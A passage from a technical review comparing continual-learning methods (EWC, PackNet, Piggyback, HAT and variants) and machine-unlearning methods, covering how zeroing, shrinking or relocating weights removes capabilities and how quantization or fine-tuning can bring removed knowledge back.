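The best-known soft method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After training on task A, the program stores each weight's value θ*ᵢ and estimates its importance Fᵢ, which is roughly how sharply task A's loss curves when that weight moves. It then trains on task B with the loss

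$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights. The constant λ sets the penalty's overall strength.

In the one-parameter model, suppose task A left w at 0 and task B's loss is (w − 1)²/2. With the penalty, w settles at 1/(1 + λF), which is 0.05 when λF is 19. A small gradient weight, by contrast, only slows w's movement toward 1. But no finite penalty keeps w at exactly 0, and the penalty gives no protection where F is 0.

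Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST, where each task is to recognize handwritten digits after a different fixed shuffle of the pixels. Plain gradient descent forgot the earlier tasks. An equal penalty on every weight reduced the forgetting but left the network too little freedom to learn the next task, while EWC did well on both. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC forgets much less than unprotected training and learns new tasks slightly less efficiently.

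On sets of ten Atari games, EWC learned several games, while ordinary training never retained more than one, but EWC still scored below ten separately trained networks. Errors in its importance scores may explain the shortfall. Adding noise only in directions that the scores rated as irrelevant should not have affected performance on a game, but it reduced performance as much as noise that merely favoured the less important weights. *Layers Matter* (2026) adds that EWC can penalize two layers equally even when one is ten times more sensitive to changes.

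### Freezing weights and learning masks

PackNet, by Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, protects old tasks in three steps:

1. Train on a task, then prune the network by setting the smallest 50% or 75% of that task's weights in each layer to zero.
2. Retrain the surviving weights on the same task to repair the damage, then freeze them permanently.
3. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, which can use the frozen weights but not change them.

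A stored mask records which weights each task uses. When the network runs an old task, the mask switches off all weights added later, so the output is exactly what it was before they were added. Mallya and Lazebnik also freeze the biases and the running averages of batch normalization, which a mask on weights doesn't cover.

PackNet started with VGG-16, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and added tasks on birds, cars and flowers. Pruning half the weights raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 29.3%, and adding the three tasks didn't raise it further. With Learning without Forgetting, a soft method that trains the network to preserve its earlier responses, the error rose to 39.2%. PackNet's increase in error is therefore small and known before the new tasks are added.

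*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) avoids even that drawback because it never changes the original weights. This guarantees that the ImageNet error stays at 28.4%. For each new task, the method learns a new output layer and a binary mask over the original weights, using the straight-through estimator (STE) to train the mask. Every weight has a latent value that starts at 0.01, and the mask keeps the weight if that value is at least 0.005. On each of five added tasks, the masked VGG-16 was either better than a separately fine-tuned network or within 0.1 percentage points of it. With ResNet-50 as the original network, it was between 0.9 and 4.3 points worse.

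### Hard attention to the task

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, combine learned gates with gradient masks. Their method, HAT, gives every unit (a neuron or convolutional filter) a trainable number e for each task, and multiplies the unit's output by the gate

$$a = \text{sigmoid}(s\,e)$$

The gate is a relaxation whose steepness s rises during training. In each pass through the data, s grows from batch b = 1 to the last batch B as

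$$s = \frac{1}{s_{\max}} + \left(s_{\max} - \frac{1}{s_{\max}}\right)\frac{b-1}{B-1}$$

With the usual s_max of 400, all gates start each pass near 0.5. A unit with e = 0.01 has a gate of 0.88 halfway through and 0.98 at the end, while one with e = 0.1 is above 0.99 after an eighth of the pass.

Steep gates are almost flat except near e = 0, so the numbers e received weak gradients. Serrà and colleagues compensate by dividing out the derivative of the steep sigmoid and multiplying by s_max times the derivative of an ordinary one:

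$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e} \;\rightarrow\; s_{\max}\,\sigma(e)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(e)\bigr)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid. The forward pass uses a steep gate and the backward pass uses a gentle slope, so HAT trains its gates much as it would with a straight-through estimator.

After each task, HAT keeps the largest gate value that each unit has had on any task so far. These maxima determine how much later tasks can change the weights. For a weight from unit j to unit i, with maxima aⱼ and aᵢ, the gradient becomes

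$$g'_{ij} = \bigl[1 - \min(a_i, a_j)\bigr]\,g_{ij}$$

Taking the minimum makes sense because an old task uses a weight only if the units at both ends are active. If both gates are 1, the factor is 0 and the weight is frozen. If either gate is 0, no old task depends on the weight, so it can train normally.

If both gates are at 0.95, the gradient is multiplied by 0.05. In the one-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the new task's optimum by 0.995. The weight has moved 39% of the way after 100 steps and more than 99% after 1,000. An EWC penalty with λF = 19 would hold the same weight 5% of the way there indefinitely. Adam would make the weight move faster by cancelling the constant factor. Serrà and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, which doesn't cancel it.

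Gates at 0.95 should be rare at the usual s_max of 400, because a gate has that value only if e is about 0.007, and e starts at a typical size of 1. With s_max at 25, the lowest value the researchers recommend, e must be about 0.12. They also tried schedules in which s grows without limit, which gives exactly binary gates and no forgetting, but overall results were worse.

### How much does each method forget?

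Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order, repeating this ten times. They gave a score of 0 to a network that matches joint training on all the tasks and −1 to one that guesses at random. After eight tasks, HAT scored −0.06, EWC −0.25 and unprotected training −0.66. The score also penalizes failure to learn new tasks, so progressive networks, which add new columns of neurons and freeze the old ones, scored −0.11 even though they cannot forget. On ten tasks made from the CIFAR image datasets, HAT scored −0.09 and EWC −0.18.

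More recent comparisons report backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks from the end of training on each task to the end of the whole series. The table gives results from *Continual Learning of Achieving Forgetting-free and Positive Knowledge Transfer* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each entry is the final accuracy in percent, with backward transfer in percentage points in brackets.

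| Series | EWC | HAT | Piggyback | Separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 90.0 (−4) | 90.4 (0) | 95.7 (0) | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 68.8 (−2) | 72.1 (0) | 69.8 (0) | 79.6 |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses, 20 tasks | 41.5 (−3) | 55.9 (0) | 48.5 (0) | 61.0 |
| MiniImageNet, 20 tasks | 52.0 (−12) | 59.8 (−3) | 73.6 (0) | 69.5 |
| Five different datasets, 5 tasks | 86.6 (−5) | 91.3 (−1) | 93.3 (0) | 93.6 |

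EWC forgot something on every series of tasks, HAT forgot slightly on two, and Piggyback never forgot. HAT can forget a little because its gates are only almost binary. Zero forgetting didn't guarantee good accuracy. On the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Piggyback scored only one point higher than EWC and almost ten points lower than separate networks.

PackNet also shows zero forgetting. *A continual learning survey* (2019) found that it had the highest average accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while EWC's accuracy on the first four tasks dropped noticeably during training on the fifth. In *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PackNet again forgot nothing on a series of ten robot-control tasks. Its average performance was 0.29, compared with 0.02 for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's own method forgot a little and scored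 0.34, though its uncertainty range overlaps with PackNet's.

*Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) provides the most useful comparison for soft gradient weights. Its method, SPG, gives each weight an importance score γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weight's gradient by 1 − γ. The paper also uses the same scores in EWC's penalty, which separates the effect of how weights are protected from the effect of which weights are protected. The table shows averages over five series of dissimilar tasks (10 to 100 tasks each) and, in the last column, over four series of similar tasks.

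| Method | Backward transfer, dissimilar tasks | Final accuracy, dissimilar tasks (%) | Final accuracy, similar tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −12.3 | 42.8 | 85.3 |
| EWC | −10.9 | 45.1 | 85.2 |
| EWC's penalty with SPG's scores | −8.9 | 54.6 | 85.5 |
| SPG (soft gradient mask) | −4.0 | 61.8 | 87.4 |
| HAT (almost hard gradient mask) | 0.0 | 55.4 | 82.3 |

Of these methods, only HAT prevented forgetting, but SPG had the best final accuracy because it learned new tasks better. SPG also forgot less than the penalty that used the same scores. The one-parameter model predicts that SPG would forget more than the penalty in long training, but Konishi and colleagues used early stopping and plain gradient descent, which both favour small gradient weights. They also tuned each method's settings, so the penalty's strength was chosen to balance remembering old tasks with learning new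 ones. SPG's advantage might shrink in longer training or under Adam.

### What hard protection costs

Frozen weights can't learn anything new, so each added task leaves less capacity for later ones. Mallya and Lazebnik count about 134 million weights in the main layers of VGG-16. Pruning half of them after ImageNet leaves 67 million free. The next task keeps a quarter of those, leaving about 50 million, and the one after that leaves about 37 million. The error on cars was 16.0% when that task came first after ImageNet, 18.3% when second and 19.9% when third. In *Piggyback*, with five added tasks, moving a task from first to last raised PackNet's error by 4 to 7 points. *Ternary Feature Masks* (2020) reports a similar decline on ImageNet split into ten tasks, where PackNet beat the paper's own method on the first three tasks and then fell behind as capacity ran short.

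HAT can run out of capacity much faster. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, Konishi and colleagues found that HAT had completely blocked 16% of the weights after one task, 98% after ten and 99.6% after twenty. SPG had completely blocked 5% by the end. HAT's gradient rule probably wastes some capacity, because it stores one maximum per unit instead of recording which units each task used together. Suppose each task uses a random half of the units in every layer. After two tasks, 75% of the units have been active, so HAT freezes about 56% of the weights, although the tasks only used about 44%. To slow the loss of capacity, HAT penalizes using units that no earlier task has used, but not reusing old ones.

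Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, trained HAT on 50 permuted-MNIST tasks. Its average accuracy started to fall steeply at about the eighth task, when almost no free weights remained. Their variant, AdaHAT, replaces the factor of 0 on used weights with a tiny positive factor. This factor is smaller for weights used by more of the earlier tasks, and it grows when free capacity runs short. The results below are for 20 tasks.

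| Method | Backward transfer | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −68.1 | 32.6 |
| EWC | −42.0 | 52.3 |
| HAT | −0.1 | 67.6 |
| HAT with a constant factor of 10⁻⁶ on used weights | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| AdaHAT | −14.7 | 79.9 |

AdaHAT lost about 15 points on old tasks but still finished 12 points ahead. The setting that controls its factors was only 10⁻⁶, yet raising it to 10⁻⁵ caused significantly more forgetting. Such small factors probably matter because of how Adam scales its steps. When little capacity remains, AdaHAT's factor on a weight that one earlier task used is about 10⁻⁵. That factor shrinks a gradient of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹, but with the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, Adam still takes a step about 9% of the normal length. With a factor of 10⁻⁶, the step is about 1% of the normal length.

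The same paper suggests that hard masks can fail to protect old knowledge if they miss some paths. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, HAT's backward transfer was −45.6, almost as bad as the −48.8 of a version that blocked no gradients. A plausible cause is batch normalization's running averages, which a gradient mask doesn't reach.

Freezing also stops new tasks from improving old ones. When Konishi and colleagues tested similar tasks, such as recognizing different people's handwriting, later training raised SPG's accuracy on earlier tasks by 1.8 points on average. HAT's accuracy on earlier tasks stayed the same, and its final accuracy was lower than an unprotected network's. Piggyback's masks are independent, so its added tasks can't help each other. Wang, Wu and colleagues partly overcome this limitation by combining binary masks with limited updates to the output layers of similar old tasks,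 which raised accuracy on those tasks by about one point.

PackNet is also hard to use when the series of tasks isn't fixed in advance. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that it doesn't suit an unknown number of tasks. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) tested it on ten robot tasks that each appeared twice. PackNet couldn't resume training weights it had frozen, so the researchers had to treat the second appearances as ten new tasks.

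### From forgetting to leakage

Research on continual learning confirms that blocking updates prevents drift, and this applies directly to gradient routing. The capacity problem is milder in gradient routing because retain data can still train all the shared parameters.

But low forgetting under a soft method doesn't imply low leakage. Continual learning protects old knowledge from new data, so it counts as a success if the model learns the new task in weights that the old task doesn't need. For a developer who wants to remove the new capability later, storing it in shared weights is leakage. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both shared, an old task depends only on w₁, and a new task is learned entirely in w₂. EWC gives w₂ an importance of 0, so forgetting is zero even though the shared weights hold the whole new capability.

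Every example in these experiments also has a task label. HAT selects its gates by task during both training and use, and PackNet requires known task boundaries. None of the comparisons includes unlabelled examples from the new task, which are a major source of leakage under hard gradient masks.

Piggyback also shows that a perfect gradient mask can't prevent relearning. The original weights never receive a gradient from the new task, so deleting the task's mask and output layer restores the original network exactly. But anyone with the task's data can learn another mask as quickly as the first time. The original network doesn't even need relevant training. With random weights, a learned mask and output layer still picked the correct bird species out of 200 about 34% of the time.

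## In unlearning, does zeroing weights remove more than shrinking them?

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted capability, so the developer has to choose which existing weights may change and how to change them. The selection can be hard, where each weight changes freely or not at all, or soft. The developer can then set the selected weights to zero, shrink them, or fine-tune them from their current values. Most published methods pair one kind of selection with one kind of change, so their results rarely show which of the two was responsible.

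### Choosing weights by their gradients

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, use a hard selection with fine-tuning. They compute the gradient of the loss on forget data in the trained model and give each weight θᵢ a mask value:

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\partial L_{\text{forget}} / \partial \theta_i\right| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold γ is usually the median, so half of the weights can be updated and the other half keep their original values. The researchers fine-tune the first half on forget images with random wrong labels and on retain images with correct ones. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) points out that the mask leaves the loss function unchanged and only determines which weights gradient descent can update.

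Fan and colleagues also built a soft version, which doesn't fix the threshold in advance and may leave small changes throughout the network. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, unlearned a random 10% or 50% of the training images, and compared the resulting network with one retrained without those images. Figures closer to the retrained network's are better.

| Measure (%) | Retrained, 10% | Hard, 10% | Soft, 10% | Retrained, 50% | Hard, 50% | Soft, 50% |
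|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on forget images | 5.24 | 2.85 | 4.19 | 7.91 | 7.75 | 3.41 |
| Accuracy on retain images | 100.00 | 99.62 | 99.74 | 100.00 | 94.28 | 99.62 |
| Accuracy on test images | 94.26 | 93.93 | 93.44 | 91.72 | 89.29 | 91.82 |
| Membership test | 12.88 | 14.39 | 19.49 | 19.29 | 16.99 | 31.50 |
| Average gap to retraining | 0 | 1.15 | 2.19 | 0 | 2.65 | 4.30 |

The hard mask has the smaller average gap in both cases, and Fan and colleagues suggest that strict sparsity helps unlearning. But this ranking depends entirely on the membership test. Without it, the soft version would have the smaller average gap, with 0.72 against 1.03 for the hard one at 10%, and 1.66 against 2.77 at 50%.

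The membership test checks whether an attacker can tell that the network trained on the forget images. Methods that hardly forget score low on it (2.7 for fine-tuning on retain images alone), so the soft version's 19.49 means it overshot the retrained network, not that it still remembers the forget images. The clearest sign of weaker forgetting is the soft version's low error on forget images at 50%, but it also kept much more accuracy on retain images there. The comparison therefore gives little support to the claim that a soft selection leaks more.

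It matters which weights the mask selects. When Fan and colleagues used a random mask of the same kind to make an image generator forget airplanes, some of its outputs were noise and its pictures of other objects got worse.

*WSS-CL* (2025) multiplies each weight's gradient by a sigmoid score instead of a 0-or-1 mask. As with other soft gradient weighting, a long enough training run could still change low-scoring weights substantially.

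### Shrinking weights in proportion to their importance

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, change the weights directly, without any fine-tuning. They score importance much as elastic weight consolidation does, by averaging the squared gradient of each weight over a set of examples. Let Fᵢ(forget) be the importance of weight i on forget data and Fᵢ(all) its importance on the whole training set. The method changes a weight only if Fᵢ(forget) is more than α times Fᵢ(all), and then multiplies it by

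$$\beta_i = \min\!\left(1,\; \lambda\,\frac{F_i(\text{all})}{F_i(\text{forget})}\right)$$

Foster and colleagues started with a rule that set the selected weights to zero. They rejected it because it treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one that matters far more to the forget data. Under this rule, protecting performance on the retain data requires a high threshold, which leaves too many weights that matter to the forget data unchanged. The table compares the rules for α = 10.

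| Importance ratio, forget to all | Zeroing | Shrinking, λ = 1 | Shrinking, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The multiplier falls smoothly from 1 at the threshold when λ equals α, but when λ is 1 it drops immediately to about 0.1, which makes the rule almost as abrupt as zeroing.

The formula also limits how far a weight can shrink. The whole training set includes the forget data, so if forget data makes up 1% of it, Fᵢ(all) is at least 1% of Fᵢ(forget). The ratio can't exceed 100, and with λ at 1 even a weight that only the forget data uses keeps 1% of its value. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes the method with a single factor for all selected weights, which is at least 0 and less than 1, so zeroing is the lowest setting.

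Foster and colleagues found that their method was competitive on image classifiers with unlearning methods that retrain. They argue for shrinking weights because it preserves performance on retain data, and they don't claim that it removes more than zeroing.

### Deleting whole neurons

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) set all the input and output weights of selected neurons to zero. They score a neuron by its average absolute activation on forget data divided by the same average on retain data. At each of 50 steps, they delete the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores and recompute the scores, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

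For OPT-6.7B, a language model, the forget data was computer code and the retain data was general text. Cutting accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. Keeping the loss on general text to 5% limited the cut in accuracy on code to about 35%. Deleting a neuron removes everything it does, and in an ordinary model few neurons work only on code.

The result also depended on the type of neuron deleted. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, the largest gap between the drops on code and general text was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In a Pythia model of similar size, the gaps were almost equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text.

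### Rounding can undo a small edit

Developers often quantize a finished language model to save memory, rounding each weight to one of a few values. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.52 rounds to 0.5. If unlearning moves that weight to 0.51, it still rounds to 0.5, so quantization undoes the edit.

| Change to a weight of 0.52 | New value | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.5 |
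| Slight fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| Shrinking to a half | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| Shrinking to a tenth | 0.052 | 0.1 |
| Shrinking to a twentieth | 0.026 | 0 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 |

Rounding thus tends to restore a slightly edited weight, while it can finish off a heavily shrunk one. A zero stays at zero.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that this happens in practice. They give the rounding rule for N bits as

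$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where the maximum runs over a block of weights. The step Δ is 16 times larger with 4 bits than with 8. Because it depends on the largest weight, shrinking a whole block to a tenth shrinks the step by the same factor. Every weight then keeps its place on the grid, and the block's pattern survives just as well as before.

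The researchers tested several unlearning methods on a language model trained on the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent raises the loss on forget data, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats forget text as an example of a bad answer. To protect general ability, both also need either training on retain data or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. The table shows how closely the model's continuations matched the novels' text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

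| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained on retain data only | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Averaged over the methods that protect general ability, the unlearned models retained 21% of the forget knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit rounding. The retrained model hardly changed after rounding, so rounding restored the knowledge of the novels that the original weights held rather than creating it. Two more advanced rounding methods gave similar results on news articles. Gradient ascent without protection stayed at 0 after rounding, but that model had also lost its ability to answer questions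 about the retain data.

Zhang and colleagues blame small edits. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for training a model such as Llama 3 8B. They write that an edit must exceed Δ, the gap between adjacent quantized values, to survive rounding. This is a little too strict. If the gap is 0.1 and the weights are evenly spread, an edit of 0.01 changes the rounded value of about one weight in ten, each by the full 0.1. In *QUAIL* (2026), more than 99.9% of weights kept the same 4-bit value after standard unlearning. By the same arithmetic, the typical edit was less than a thousandth of the gap.

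As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose combining a hard selection with larger edits. They score each module (an attention head or an MLP, for example) by the size of its forget gradient, let only the top 1% to 10% of modules change, and raise the learning rate to between 0.00005 and 0.0002. On the novels, the 4-bit score fell from 66.0 to 0.0 for NPO with retain training and from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the penalty. The edits survive rounding because they are larger, and the mask limits the damage they cause.

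This remedy has drawbacks. One version scored almost 0 on tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness. After 4-bit rounding, another version, NPO with the penalty, answered questions about the novels slightly better than NPO without the remedy (36.9 against 34.2), even though it no longer reproduced their text.

Later work confirms the problem but shows that unlearning by fine-tuning can avoid it. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) repeats the test on Llama-2-7b, again finds the worst degradation at 4 bits, and proposes training low-rank adapters instead of all the weights. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) edits selected layers and still reports more memorization at 4 bits than at 8. *KUDA* (2026) pushes the model's internal representations away from their old values and finds no consistent recovery after 4-bit rounding, though general ability falls somewhat.

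*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also reports low memorization after rounding. On news articles, its two memorization scores rose by 4.7 and 9.4 points, to 5.8 and 28.8, but a retrained model scored higher on both, at 20.1 and 35.4. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers an explanation that depends on more than the size of the edit. If the unlearning objective stays low over a wide region around the edited weights, rounding can move the weights without taking them out of that region. Zeroing weights is therefore not the only way to make unlearning survive rounding.

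### Moving knowledge into removable experts

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* combines shrinking with deletion. Its method, REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts), published in October 2026, works on pretrained mixture-of-experts models in which a router picks eight of 128 or 256 experts for each token. It has five stages:

1. In each layer, the program counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text. It copies the eight experts with the largest difference and scales the originals of those eight by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
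2. The model trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text may update only the copies and the routers, and general text may update only the original experts and the routers. The copies are switched off for general text.
3. The developer deletes the copies.
4. A light round of the unlearning method RMU cleans up what remains in the original experts.
5. Before any further fine-tuning, the developer puts the copies back, trains the complete model, and deletes them again before release.

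Two extra losses act on the router during the second stage. One pushes it to give the copies at least 65% or 75% (depending on the model) of its weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The other keeps the copies out of the top eight on general text.

The scaling factor is a compromise between leaving the original experts at full strength and setting them to zero. At full strength, they would compete with their copies for hazardous text, and separation would take much more training. According to the paper, setting them to zero would severely damage general ability, but it reports no experiment that tests this. The scaled experts are then retrained on general text, and their hazardous knowledge fades because nothing reinforces it.

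In four of the six combinations of model and subject, the researchers set the copies' learning rate to zero during this stage, so training changed only the router and the original experts. All the hazardous knowledge in the copies therefore came from the copying.

The table shows one of these cases, Qwen3.5 with biology as the subject. WMDP-Bio is the biology part of WMDP, and guessing scores 25% on it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

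| Model | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Trained with copies | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Copies deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Copies deleted, then cleanup | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Copies put back after cleanup | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Deleting the copies lowered the score by 18.9 points, and the cleanup with RMU, a form of fine-tuning, lowered it by another 30.5, so most of the immediate drop came from fine-tuning. RMU applied directly to the original model with the same settings reached 41.6%, so the earlier stages lowered the final score by about 9 points. MMLU accuracy fell mainly in related subjects, from 86.9% to 66.9% in biology and health, compared with 81.7% to 79.0% elsewhere.

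A control experiment on another model, Intern-S2, shows that the effect of deletion depends on which experts are deleted. Deleting the copies lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9% on average over five draws. Both kinds of deletion had almost the same effect on MMLU.

The researchers also removed parts of the second stage and measured WMDP-Bio on Intern-S2 after deletion, before any cleanup.

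| Training before deletion | WMDP-Bio after deletion (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64.3 |
| Copies left on for general text | 65.9 |
| No router losses | 70.2 |
| Gradient mask only | 68.4 |

The router losses made the most difference. Switching the copies off for general text helped only alongside those losses; without them, it left more hazardous knowledge than the gradient mask alone. Each row is a single run, so differences of one or two points may not be reliable.

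### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with life-science data removed. On Qwen3.5, a separately tuned version of RMU was the best of nine competing methods before fine-tuning, but its WMDP-Bio score then rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 84.0% after the same fine-tuning. REX's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. REX also had the lowest score of all usable methods for both subjects on all three models.

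REX had an advantage over the other methods because its copies were present during fine-tuning and the developer deleted them afterwards. The next table gives WMDP-Bio scores before and after fine-tuning, to separate that advantage from the effect of deletion.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU only | 41.6 → 78.8 | 33.3 → 81.0 | 48.5 → 71.5 |
| Copies deleted and cleanup, then fine-tuned | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
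| REX: fine-tuned with copies, then deleted | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |

Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so the middle row is the better guide to what they could recover. In that row, the score on Qwen3.5 rose by 30.6 points, almost as much as the 37.2 for RMU alone. REX's smaller rise of 10.4 points applies to a developer who finishes fine-tuning before release. The paper doesn't test further fine-tuning of the released model.

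The middle row also suggests that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but left the effect of deletion in place. On Qwen3.5, the score was 62.9% after deletion alone and 63.0% after cleanup and fine-tuning. On Intern-S2, the scores were 64.3% and 64.6%. The pattern isn't universal, because Gemma 4 ended at 55.7%, well below its 70.2% after deletion alone, and some of the cleanup also lasted on the cybersecurity part of the test.

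The fine-tuning data contained no life science, so this did not test relearning on forget data. The original attention layers and embeddings, which had learned from hazardous text during pretraining, also remained in the model. In a test that did fine-tune on forget data, a model trained with SGTM relearned much more slowly than one treated with RMU.

### Relearning after half the neurons are gone

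Zeroing weights doesn't stop the rest of a network from relearning what was removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to recognize the names of people, places and organizations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, zeroed the weights of the top half, and retrained the model on the same task. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that were correct.

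| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| Retrained for 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| Retrained for 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability after the deletion and recovered nearly all of it after retraining for two passes through the data, but the concept had moved. Before deletion, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and an earlier layer had the largest share, 20%. The neurons that took over the concept had often responded to related words before. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

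This is strong evidence that a network can relearn a deleted concept, but weaker evidence that the concept survived deletion. The researchers retrained on the full set of labelled examples, and recovery took two passes, not much faster than the three passes of the original fine-tuning. A useful comparison would have been to train a model that had the same neurons missing but had never learned the task.

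The DistilGPT2 results also cast doubt on how the neurons were selected. Deleting the neurons that responded most strongly to place names hurt the model much less than deleting random ones, so the top-ranked neurons weren't the ones the task most depended on. The randomly pruned model had much more to recover, which could explain why it recovered more slowly. Lo and colleagues instead read the slower recovery as a sign that concept neurons are special.

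### Separating location from zeroing

To test location fairly, researchers need a model in which they know where the knowledge is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built such models by gradient masking. They continued training two pretrained language models on invented personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided the invented people into six groups. Each group's details could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the maskable weights. Three groups became the forget data and the other three the retain data.

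The researchers then compared existing unlearning methods with OracleGrad, which has the unfair advantage of changing only the weights that actually store the forget details. It raises the loss on forget data and lowers it on retain data, without setting any of those weights to zero. A localization score measured how well each method's changes matched the true location of those details, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. OracleGrad scored 0.915 on email addresses. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO and the strongest existing method in the comparison, scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the forget answers almost as well.

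To see what would resurface, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on other personal details and asked for the forgotten ones up to 200 times. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses, but it and SimNPO were equally resistant on numerical details such as phone numbers, so knowing the location didn't always help. The two methods also use different losses, which may explain part of the gap on email addresses.

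These results suggest that where a model is changed matters more than whether its weights are zeroed. OracleGrad resisted recovery without zeroing anything, while zeroing random experts in Intern-S2 removed almost nothing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) similarly proposes that edits will last longer in the layers where a model looks up a fact than in the later layers that extract the answer, because an attacker might find another way to extract it.

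A simple model shows when the choice between zeroing and shrinking matters. Suppose the selected weights contribute a share c of the capability, the rest of the network contributes 1 − c, and these contributions are additive. Zeroing the selected weights leaves 1 − c of the capability, and shrinking them to a tenth leaves 1 − 0.9c.

| Share in the selected weights | Left after zeroing | Left after shrinking to a tenth |
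|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 70% |
| 95% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 10.9% |

In the REX experiment on Qwen3.5, deleting the copies removed about a third of the score above chance, which roughly matches the first row. In that case, shrinking the copies to a tenth would have removed nearly as much. But when the selection is almost perfect, shrinking leaves several times as much of that score as zeroing does.

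In this model, shrinking every selected weight by the same factor doesn't give a better trade-off either. If the selected weights also hold a share d of general ability, zeroing them removes c and loses d, while shrinking them removes 0.9c and loses 0.9d. Foster and colleagues' method can do better because it shrinks each weight according to how much the forget data depends on it.

A researcher could compare the methods directly on Boglioni and colleagues' models by zeroing, shrinking or fine-tuning the same known weights and then running the same relearning test. Zeroing would probably remove a lot of general ability in these models, because those weights also store what the model learned from ordinary text. SGTM and GRAM avoid most of that loss by reserving the removable weights from the start of training.

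## Can a network recover a feature that has been scaled down?

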